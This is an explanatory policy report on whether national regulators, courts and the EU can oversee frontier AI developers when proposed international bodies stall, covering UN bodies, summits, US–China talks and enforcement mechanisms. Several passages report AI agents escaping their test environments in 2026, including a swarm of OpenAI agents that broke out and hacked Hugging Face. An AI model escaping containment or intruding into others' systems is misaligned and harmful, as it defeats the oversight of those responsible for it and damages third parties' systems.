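# National regulators and courts as the fallback for overseeing frontier AI

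## What would it mean for AI oversight to fall back to national authorities?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and only a few companies can afford to train them. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some of those companies have proposed international bodies to oversee this work, but there is no international body with binding power over developers. Unless one is created, public oversight has to come from individual countries and from the European Union, which makes binding law for its own market.

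The definition above is common, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists others. Some writers define frontier models by relative capability, as companies did in their safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Others add danger to the definition, and a few dismiss the term as hype. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) includes danger, defining a frontier model as a broadly trained model capable enough to put public safety at risk.

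Neither version is easy to write into a statute, because this year's most capable model will be ordinary next year, and nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has trained and tested it. Lawmakers have therefore often used computing power as a stand-in. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield wrote that 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training computation had become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny, about five times his figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The main advantage of this measure is that a company can estimate it before training starts. It is still a proxy, and the Beijing-based World Internet Conference declined to use any fixed threshold in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), defining the frontier by capability alone.

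### Six tasks under one word

"Oversight" covers at least six different jobs, and a government can be good at one while having no power at all over another.

- Setting rules: California and the EU place binding duties on developers of the most capable models, as the trade outlet Biometric Update notes in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*
- Obtaining information: a developer notifies the government before a very large training run, one of the duties that Belfield discusses.
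- Testing: US officials examine some models before release, under a process that Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, describes as voluntary, with classified benchmarks.
- Stopping or restricting: in June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.
- Punishing breaches: a regulator fines a developer that concealed a serious incident.
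- Compensating harm: a court orders a developer to pay the owner of computers that its AI agents (programs that use a model to act on their own) broke into.

The tasks depend on one another. A stop order issued without good information is partly a guess, and the June order shows how blunt the result can be. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update adds that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could have it reviewed.

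### What the proposed international bodies would do

The most prominent recent proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a very short text published by the office of Finland's president on 21 September 2026. In it, 22 leaders ask UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance at breaking into computer networks, beyond which a model calls for new precautions. The Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the text is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at launch.

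Researchers had already examined the options in more detail. Maas and Villalobos catalogued seven institutional models in 2023, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Ho, Barnhart and colleagues set out four in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). One would spread access to AI and another would pool safety research. The two that bear on oversight are a scientific commission and a governance organisation. Combined with the leaders' call, these two give four functions: scientific assessment, standards, verification and convening.

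The important difference between these functions is how much legal force each one needs. A rule is binding if breaking it has a legal consequence. A treaty binds the states that join it, and normally binds companies only through those states' own laws. Chesterman gives the example of the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which states committed to keep their digital legislation in line with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

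Scientific assessment needs no binding power. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports aim to be "policy-relevant" without telling governments what to do. AI already has something similar in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations and made no specific policy recommendations. The obstacles are scientific and political rather than legal. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas the IPCC assessment they used for comparison rested on some 14,000 papers. They also worried that governments would politicise the commission's work.

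Writing standards does not require binding power either, but ensuring that they are followed usually does. An international committee can specify how to test a model or what records a developer should keep, but it cannot decide who must comply, who inspects or what the penalty is. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for civil aviation, but much of the enforcement comes from states, which can close their airspace to flights from countries without the organization's certification. Persuasion is sometimes enough. Ho and colleagues observe that many countries outside the Financial Action Task Force follow its rules against money laundering because they think it is in their interest.

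Consent alone is not enough for the more intrusive kinds of verification. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends inspectors to check that states are not secretly building nuclear facilities. An AI equivalent would probably inspect data centres. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a UN advisory brief, calls computing power one of the most promising places to check what developers are doing, since they cannot train frontier models without it. Light verification, in which states report on themselves, needs little legal force, but inspectors who arrive at short notice need a right of entry that the state has granted in advance.

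Even the IAEA cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that its inspectors report to its board, that the board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, and that the agency's authority ends there. People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" sometimes seem to have in mind an agency with more power than the IAEA has.

Convening states looks the easiest of the four, but it depends on someone knowing that a model has crossed the threshold, which implies a duty to report it. The meeting can also impose nothing unless states agreed beforehand that it could. In June 2026, OpenAI's leaders asked for more than a meeting. They wanted an organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Such a slowdown could begin as a voluntary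 pact, but unless the obligation were binding, it probably wouldn't survive the first participant with a strong reason to leave.

### Why "return" is the wrong word

If plans for a world AI body stall, oversight will stay with national governments rather than return to them, because they never handed the relevant powers to such a body. Chesterman finds that most binding law on AI comes from states, while the great majority of global norms are non-binding. The EU is a partial exception because its members did transfer rule-making to a shared institution, but that transfer does not depend on anything the UN does.

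Several of the ambitious proposals would also have left the daily work to national authorities. Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries but not regulate companies directly. National regulators would apply the agreed minimum standards to local firms. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. They would take all these steps under domestic law. Belfield proposes a more intrusive agency that would monitor firms and data centres and might inspect them itself, but he too starts from domestic regulation, which the agency would harmonise and check.

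Any loss would therefore be of coordination that the world has never had: comparable tests, shared incident reports, and some assurance that a strict country is not just sending business to a lax one. That loss could still be serious. Trager and colleagues expected country-by-country regulation to be inadequate in some places and disjointed in others. Ho and colleagues raised the more serious concern that national rules may fail to protect even the country that adopts them, because people use models across borders and accidents and misuse spread across them too. How serious this is for a country depends a good deal on its relationship to the developer.

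### Which country can bind which company

To regulate a company, a state needs a recognised legal link to it. Suppose a developer has its headquarters in California, trains a model in a Norwegian data centre and sells access to it in Germany. The United States can regulate the developer on the ground of nationality, because it is an American company. Norway can regulate what happens in the data centre because it is on Norwegian territory. Germany and the EU can act because the company does business in Germany and its product affects people there. Effects are the most contested ground when all the conduct took place abroad, though competition authorities have long relied on them against foreign cartels.

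A state can have the right to make a rule without being able to enforce it. German officials, for example, cannot search an office in San Francisco without American consent. Enforcement powers therefore differ between host states, where developers are based, and market states, which can bind a foreign developer mainly because it sells or operates there. A host state can demand documents from the people who wrote them, send inspectors into their offices and halt a training run. A market state can fine a local subsidiary, block sales, or require disclosure as a condition of access to its customers. These powers give it leverage if its market is large, but the company can always leave.

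A country that is only a market for an AI company has the most power over it when there is a product to sell. But the widely reported incidents of 2026, in which AI agents got out of their test environments, all happened before the systems reached customers. Regulators also face a limit after release, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no authority can recall them.

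Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so the leaders who signed the September call mostly represent market states. Even a host state can oversee developers only if it is willing to use its powers. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls covering the weights of certain advanced models. Chesterman recounts that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

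### Regulators before harm, courts mostly after

Within a country, the authorities that matter most are regulators and courts, and they act at different times. A regulator can act before anything has gone wrong. In Belfield's sketch of how far this might go, a developer first notifies the regulator of a training run, later has to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and eventually needs permission to release the model. A legislature would have to grant these powers, and the regulator would need staff able to judge the safety argument.

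A court usually acts after someone claims to have suffered harm or a prosecutor alleges a crime. The parties produce evidence, and the judgment binds those parties. But a judge can also issue an injunction before a threatened harm occurs, and courts decide whether a regulator has exceeded its powers. The main advantage of courts is that they already exist and can apply laws written without AI in mind.

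Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments underrate that advantage. In *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, an article carried by cash.ch, he said that a global agreement would take years, but that the EU and the US government could hold leading developers to account now by enforcing European law and the laws against computer intrusion, and by making developers liable. He argued that the prospect of prison terms or fines in the billions would soon end reckless conduct. The threat probably would change behaviour, but it is much less clear that it would be enough. Deterrence works on a company that expects to be caught and can pay, and damages cannot repair harm on the scale feared by the leaders who signed the call.

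### Three possible outcomes

National authorities might together perform all six tasks well enough that an international body would add little. They might perform only some of the tasks, or perform them only in countries that host developers. Or the companies might keep making the decisions themselves, even where laws and institutes formally exist.

The early evidence does not favour the first outcome. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write parts of it into law. They also found no established way to check, before a model's release, its developer's judgment that the risks were acceptable. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in evaluation,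 verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. The results are not meant as a ranking, and public documents may miss what governments do in private, but the pattern is plausible because it is easier to set up an office than to give it something to check and the power to check it.

Partial oversight and company control can look alike from the outside. A country may have an AI law, a testing institute and signed commitments from developers, yet have no official who could overrule a developer's decision to release a model, or none who would learn enough in time to see a reason to. Chesterman's account allows for this situation. He writes that states keep formidable powers over markets, chips and the firms themselves, while a small number of companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release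 it.

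## Have the proposed international bodies stalled, and why?

Diplomatic efforts seldom end formally, so judging whether one has stalled requires a test. The four criteria are whether states have given the body a formal task (a mandate), whether it has money, whether the host states that matter for frontier AI (the United States and China) take part, and whether it can place a binding duty on anyone. An effort that fails all four, with no date for changing that, has stalled. One with a mandate and some money may be doing useful work even without the other two, though it can't replace a regulator.

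By this test, efforts to study and discuss AI are continuing, but most proposals to verify what developers do, or to impose binding rules on them, have never gotten started.

### The summits and the European treaty

The best-known effort is a series of summits hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park in November 2023, then by South Korea, France and, in February 2026, India. The series has no mandate, no permanent secretariat and no budget beyond what each host spends, and its texts are not binding. Governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 welcomed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, according to Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* reproduces the next summit's declaration, which describes the commitments from Bletchley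 Park and Seoul as voluntary.

The two host states, the United States and China, have not consistently signed the international declarations on AI. Both signed at Bletchley Park, but China did not sign the Seoul declaration. In Paris in February 2025, China and India signed, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada, but the United States and Britain declined, as the news agency MIA reported in *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use*.

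The summits' focus also moved away from safety. Britain called its meeting at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that Britain could not make its safety summits permanent because too many other governments began to care about AI and stopped following its agenda, until France dropped that agenda. This seems a fair judgment of the summits as a route to a governing body, though the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio did grow out of the Bletchley meeting.

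The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, took the more formal route of writing a treaty. It opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed under President Biden, alongside Britain and the EU. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and then only for those that have done so. China took no part in the negotiations, and the present US administration seems very unlikely to ratify the convention.

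Even if widely ratified, the convention would do little to constrain frontier developers. Its duties are binding, but they mainly cover governments' own use of AI and companies acting on their behalf. Each state decides how to deal with other private companies, and national security is exempt. The convention also sets no capability thresholds and doesn't provide for inspections of developers.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

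The UN has come furthest in building institutions. In August 2025 the General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, attracted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The panel has presented its first report, and the next Dialogue is due in May 2027.

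These two bodies have not stalled, since each has a mandate and a schedule, but their resources are weaker. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) find that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts are widening the gap. Neither body can impose binding rules on states or companies.

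The panel has been quicker than one might expect, though. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The panel had published a brief on how this happened by the time the General Assembly opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Such a shared account is useful, and the panel produced it within about two months without needing any power over OpenAI.

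On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on all member states. France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. But the meeting was a briefing, and the United States and China can each veto any resolution that follows.

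### The proposals of autumn 2026

Two days before that meeting, the Finnish and Norwegian leaders launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a request that UN members explore creating an institution. It has none of the four things in the test.

Press counts of the frontier AI control call's supporters vary. The launch list from the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch. The text stayed open for endorsement, so a higher count at a later date could also be correct.

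The leaders also made two demands that do not depend on a new institution. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", with enough access for independent evaluators. Only a law can make the tests mandatory, so this part of the Call is in effect addressed to the EU and to national legislatures, including those of countries that did not sign.

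Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore signed because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Singapore's proposal for a UN framework convention goes further than the Call because a convention is a treaty. A framework convention typically starts with general aims and regular meetings and leaves the hard obligations to later protocols. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer worked this way, with governments agreeing binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in Montreal two years later. This method suits a technology that changes quickly, but a state can join the framework and stay out of the protocol, which is the part that would affect developers.

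On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower request for a body that would set containment standards for AI systems capable of hacking and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her view is compatible with the Call that the Commission's president had signed less than three weeks before, but it doesn't suggest much urgency about building a new institution.

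France then made its own attempt. On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Only France had not already signed the September Call, and most of the countries that had signed in September did not sign this one.

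*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten companies signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral but not Google or Meta. The developers promise to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and a public directory would hold non-sensitive test results. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. The Paris Call therefore reaches some frontier developers directly, which the UN bodies do not, but only through promises that the companies can withdraw.

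### What Washington and Beijing will accept

The United States is willing to talk but objects to giving an international body authority. Its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in Macron's meeting without signing. At the Security Council the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On 19 November President Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also said in the speech that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly argued that wide-reaching international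 governance could hold the country back in its race with China.

China says it supports a role for the UN, and the Center on International Cooperation describes the Chinese and American statements to the Security Council as coming from opposite positions. But China signed neither the September Call nor the Paris Call, and Wilkinson and colleagues judge that it cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If they are right, China supports a UN body that discusses AI and perhaps sets standards for it, but not one that inspects data centres. American opposition makes this position easy for China to hold, because nobody will ask China to admit inspectors while the United States refuses them.

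The two governments have been more willing to deal with each other. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September, they announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent later said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents.

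Two days before the leaders met again in November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear how serious an incident would have to be to trigger an alert. This matters in practice because an American official who learns of a breakout at a US company has reasons not to tell a rival government.

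The reported result of the November meeting concerned military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries both accounts. They are consistent, but the firmer commitment appears only in the American one, and neither includes any duty on the companies that build frontier models. The US–China track does well on one part of the four-part test, because both host states participate, but offers little on the others.

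### Rivalry, weak institutions and private power

The Chatham House paper gives the fullest explanation of the deadlock, starting with rivalry. The United States has little to gain from a treaty because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and could regulate them at home. At present it prefers to shield them from regulation. Countries in the middle want access to American or Chinese technology, which makes them less willing to support strict rules.

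The institutions that might bring these states together are weak. Most cannot enforce anything, and the UN usually decides by consensus, which tends to dilute texts until everyone can accept them. American withdrawal from the World Health Organization and climate accords has weakened the system further.

The companies' power is another barrier, because they hold most of the expertise and most of the information about their own models. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years. Wilkinson and colleagues say the major private labs spend more than that in a week. They also identify a less obvious barrier, the loss of shared facts. An agreement needs some common assessment of the danger, and companies control most of the evaluations on which governments could base one.

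The paper appeared in March 2026, before the summer's incidents, so the autumn provides a rough check on it. Governments now had a common set of events to consider. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Middle powers also became bolder than the paper suggested they would. Yet neither host state moved towards a body with power over its developers. A few months is a short time, but this suggests that rivalry explains more of the deadlock than the shortage of shared facts does. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could still make agreement possible, but if so, this summer's was not big enough.

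### Leicht's case against agreeing in advance

Leicht makes a more general argument. He distinguishes agreements made before powerful AI arrives from those that respond to something it has already done, and thinks meaningful agreements of the first kind are nearly impossible. His argument about incentives closely resembles Chatham House's, but he also argues that governments were not aware of the stakes. When the Biden administration sorted the world into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips, he saw no sign of the hard bargaining he would have expected from foreign ministries that understood what was at stake. That evidence is weaker now that so many leaders talk about AI at the UN.

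Leicht's most distinctive argument is that governments change their minds about what AI is during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. A negotiation may begin with deepfakes and copyright and end with military advantage. Each time the subject changes, more senior people take over, and they have little reason to respect compromises their officials reached with other priorities in mind. Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on a marginal topic. Then AI became politically important, heads of government got involved, and the law nearly failed.

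But the AI Act did pass, so the example shows that early bargains are hard to keep, not that they collapse. Leicht admits that his model for a reactive agreement, the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, did not last. Some advance agreements have held. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any state had put one there, and no state is known to have done so since. Still, Leicht's argument seems somewhat more convincing about AI than about technology in general, because the treaty banned something no government was using, whereas frontier models already earn large sums and both host states regard them as strategic.

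His forecast has also been fairly accurate. He expected international action on AI to be narrow, transactional and reactive, with political leaders making the important decisions themselves. The US–China channel, which the two presidents agreed to after a summer of AI break-ins, fits this description closely.

### Slow rather than dead

Defenders of the UN process reply that it is young and on schedule. Tony Oweke, who helped establish the panel and the Dialogue as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that states can review the two bodies in 2027 or 2028 and could then give them a larger role in writing norms. Member states can also put a resolution to the General Assembly at any time, as both the United States and China have done on AI. Outside the UN, Britain intends to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027.

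The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the reply some support. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, eight years after Hiroshima, and it opened in 1957. The treaty that required most of the world to accept its inspections did not take effect until 1970. Anyone judging the idea in 1955 might have called it stalled. But the United States proposed that agency and the Soviet Union joined it at the start, and similar backing from the leading powers is missing today.

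The heads of several AI companies backed a slower pace of development in September, but Oweke does not expect this to change anything material at the UN in the short run, and he calls winning over the US government "an extremely uphill task". The reply therefore works well for scientific assessment and for convening states, which are under way and can continue without American enthusiasm. It works less well for verification, because a review in 2028 could at best begin a negotiation. Frontier developers will have trained several more generations of models by then, and a verification agreement would still need the consent of governments that now refuse it.

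Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, attended the Geneva Dialogue. Given the UN's limits, she would leave to national governments whatever they can do themselves and have the UN concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

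## Which oversight tasks can one country carry out alone?

Schüür's division of labour requires some way to tell which problems countries can handle by themselves. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer one. They took nine areas of AI policy, spread across data, computing power and models, and assessed each against four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

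- Cross-border harm: people outside the country that made the rules bear some of the consequences.
- Regulatory arbitrage: companies move an activity to a place with laxer rules.
- Uneven capacity: some governments lack the people or skills to do the job.
- Interoperability: national standards that do not fit together split markets or weaken safety measures.

The paper finds strong benefits from international action in five areas: oversight of compute providers (companies that rent out computing power), content provenance (records of where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. It finds lower or mixed benefits in data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary of the same work by a partner institute, the Centre for Future Generations, recommends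 national rules or lighter cooperation for these four. That goes slightly further than "mixed" benefits justify.

Chip distribution is in the weaker group even though governments argue a lot about chip exports. This may be because a handful of countries control the supply of advanced chips and can restrict it without asking anyone else.

The framework measures how much countries gain by acting together, not whether one country can act alone. Britain, for example, tests frontier models through its own institute, even though evaluations are among the areas where cooperation has strong benefits. The nine areas also do not include stopping a model, punishing a developer or compensating victims, though the four factors still help in assessing those tasks.

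### The six tasks without partners

Setting rules is the easiest task to do alone, since a legislature needs nobody's permission to regulate companies on its own territory. Other states do affect how well the rule holds. *AI regulation* models this as a game with three steps. A government decides whether to regulate local conduct, companies then adapt their products or try to escape the rule through arbitrage, and the government then tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. On this account, a national rule can survive without foreign support as long as most companies find compliance cheaper than escape. A country with a large market, or with engineers who don't want to move, can therefore demand more of companies than a country with neither.

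Interoperability problems mostly hurt small countries. Ho and colleagues warn that developers might not export powerful AI to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, so a small state with unusual requirements might lose access to a product before gaining any influence over it. Drawing on studies of China, South Korea, Singapore and Britain, United Nations University (2026) named fragmented regulation as a continuing barrier to compatible safety rules. Its cases were self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier models.

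Some problems in writing rules don't depend on other countries. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the main legal thresholds count the computation used to train a model but not inference, the computation used to run it afterwards. A model can often do better if it makes many attempts at a problem or reasons for longer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the developer uses more inference, which would put the model below the threshold. One legislature can correct this by itself, and a world body would have had to solve the same problem.

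Obtaining information is harder to do alone. A host state can order its own developers to report, but it sees only part of any activity that spans several countries. Ansari describes a user in one country sending a query to a provider based in a second, which answers it in a data centre in a third, on chips from a manufacturer based in a fourth. Incidents can also cross borders. If an AI agent escapes from a test in one country and breaks into computers in another, one government can demand the developer's logs and the other can examine the damaged machines. This is probably why incident monitoring and oversight of compute providers do so well in the four-factor analysis.

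A country can still improve its own part of the incident record without a treaty, by adopting two practices that Ansari recommends borrowing from aviation. Aviation separates reporting an incident from liability for it, and its investigators are independent of both airlines and regulators.

Any country with a competent institute and access to the model can test it alone. If British testers find that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, Britain can act on the result whatever its neighbours do. But most countries cannot run such tests and would have to trust someone else's results. The evaluation reports now produced by major AI providers' systems offer limited grounds for that trust. According to Ansari, they describe what a test found but do not let an outsider confirm that the developer reported honestly and completely.

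A country can punish the AI developers it hosts, or make them pay compensation, without foreign help. But it has less political reason to do so when most of the victims live abroad. The victims' own government has weaker legal tools against the developer and may win a judgment that it cannot collect.

Stopping a model is legally simple for a host state, but it is the one of the six tasks whose value depends most on what happens in other countries. An order that keeps a particular model off the market doesn't prevent a developer in another country from building an equivalent.

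### Enforcement at home, verification between states

Ansari's paper gives a more technical account of what one country can do. It covers only the stage when a provider is already running a model for users, which Ansari argues is the only stage at which regulators in much of the world have real leverage.

The paper sorts twenty mechanisms into three groups. Six monitor what a system is doing, for instance by counting the computation behind each query. Seven verify that the monitoring records are true, and seven enforce limits, for instance by filtering outputs or suspending a customer. Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term (two to three years), in need of research (five to ten years), or speculative. He based the ratings on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented about their commercial services in May 2026, and used the more cautious rating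 when sources disagreed.

Of the twenty mechanisms, fifteen were rated deployable now, two near-term, two in need of research and one speculative. "Deployable" means that a major provider already runs the underlying technology, often for billing or preventing abuse. It does not imply that a regulator could rely on the technology against someone determined to cheat. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two.

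Ansari then classified each mechanism by the role it could play under different authorities. A "lever" is central to what the authority can do, a "supporting" mechanism helps, and an "irrelevant" one does not. A single country has seven levers, nine supporting mechanisms and four irrelevant ones, so it can use sixteen of the twenty. The following examples show how the roles change when several countries act by agreement.

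| Mechanism | One country | Several countries by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers and tracing their requests | Lever | Supporting |
| Filtering what a model produces | Lever | Supporting |
| Suspending or switching off a deployed model | Lever | Supporting |
| Restricting where a model may run | Lever | Lever |
| Tracking inference spread over several data centres | Supporting | Lever |
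| Proof that a model ran inside a sealed hardware environment | Supporting | Lever |
| Cryptographic signatures on an agent's use of tools | Supporting | Lever |
| Reports of capability evaluations | Supporting | Lever |

Five of the seven enforcement mechanisms are levers for a single country, but only one is a lever for a group of countries. None of the seven verification mechanisms is a lever for a single country, while three are levers for a group. Enforcement suits single countries because a national regulator can write a control into law and punish a provider that ignores it, whereas a treaty relies on its members to do so. For verification, Ansari argues that a cryptographic proof is worth only as much as the authority that checks it. One regulator gains little from a proof it must check by itself, but a group of states that recognises a common checker can use the same proof across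 borders.

The argument about enforcement is convincing. The one about verification needs a qualification, because a competent national regulator could make good use of proof that a domestic company is running the model it claims to run. But the regulator cannot alone persuade a suspicious foreign government that the check was honest. The advantage of multilateral bodies therefore applies mainly to verification between states, which is also the kind that Washington and Beijing now refuse.

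The figure of sixteen mostly reflects what companies have built, since it consists of the fifteen mechanisms that providers already operate plus one that is nearly ready. Groups of countries also get sixteen in Ansari's table, including two unfinished verification methods that Ansari elsewhere calls irrelevant or blocked in every setting. Excluding those two for consistency would reduce the groups' total to fourteen. Nobody re-rated these roles independently, so small differences in the totals mean little.

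The sixteen can bind a cooperative provider inside the country, but Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state that runs models on its own hardware. They are also much less effective when someone downloads a model's weights and runs it privately, and a provider may be able to avoid them by moving inference abroad. Even within the country, inspecting individual queries is more like communications surveillance than financial reporting, and Ansari considers it unsettled whether existing privacy laws would allow enough of it.

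### What a six-month hold buys

A simple calculation shows how much a stop order depends on other states. Suppose a government holds back a domestic model for six months from the day it would otherwise have come out. Rivals abroad trail by L months and do not change their pace. Equal capability will then appear elsewhere after L months, or at home after six, whichever comes first. The delay bought is therefore the smaller of the two numbers:

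delay = min(6, L)

Suppose a country orders a domestic developer to hold back a model for six months, and foreign developers are L months behind. If L is 4, the order delays access to the capability by four months, because people can get it from a foreign developer for the last two months of the hold. If L is 7, the order delays access by the full six months, and the domestic model still comes out a month before its foreign equivalent. Extending the hold to eight months would add no delay if L is 4, and only one month if L is 7. For a country whose developers are not ahead of foreign ones, L is zero and a hold causes no delay.

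These two values are illustrations, and the real L is hard to measure. A common substitute is the open-weight lag, which is the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of a model with published weights that performs about as well. This lag compares closed models with open ones, whichever country they come from. American companies publish weights too, and the US government could hold those models back along with the closed ones. If American developers made the best open models, the lag would make foreign rivals look closer than they are. It would make them look further behind if one of the models that foreign companies keep closed were better than any open model.

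Release dates can also overstate how far a foreign laboratory trails, because it may have finished an equivalent model months before publishing it, or may never publish it. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. A model that trails by seven months on average might trail by only two in computer hacking, which could be the capability that prompted the order.

The assumption that rivals keep their pace could be wrong in either direction. Developers often learn from a leading model once it is public, sometimes by training their own systems on its answers, so holding it back could slow them down. But a foreign government might see the hold as an opportunity and spend more. If someone steals the held model's weights, L shrinks to almost nothing.

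The open-weight lag is a fairly good measure for a government that worries more about criminals than about rival states, because it roughly records how long it will be before anyone can run the capability without a provider watching. Whether a four-month lag is useful depends on what the government does with the time. It might be long enough to repair widely used software that the model can break into, but it's probably too short to pass a law.

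### Does restraint only help rivals?

The calculation is also the core of the race argument, the most common objection to acting alone. If rivals will reach the same capability within months, restraint by one state changes who develops it first but does little to prevent its development. The state that holds back also gives up revenue and perhaps a military advantage, and the leading developer may then be one that takes fewer precautions. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), like Wilkinson and colleagues, see rivalry between states as an obstacle to cooperation. Under the race argument, the same rivalry is also a reason not to act alone, which would leave very little room for oversight of any kind.

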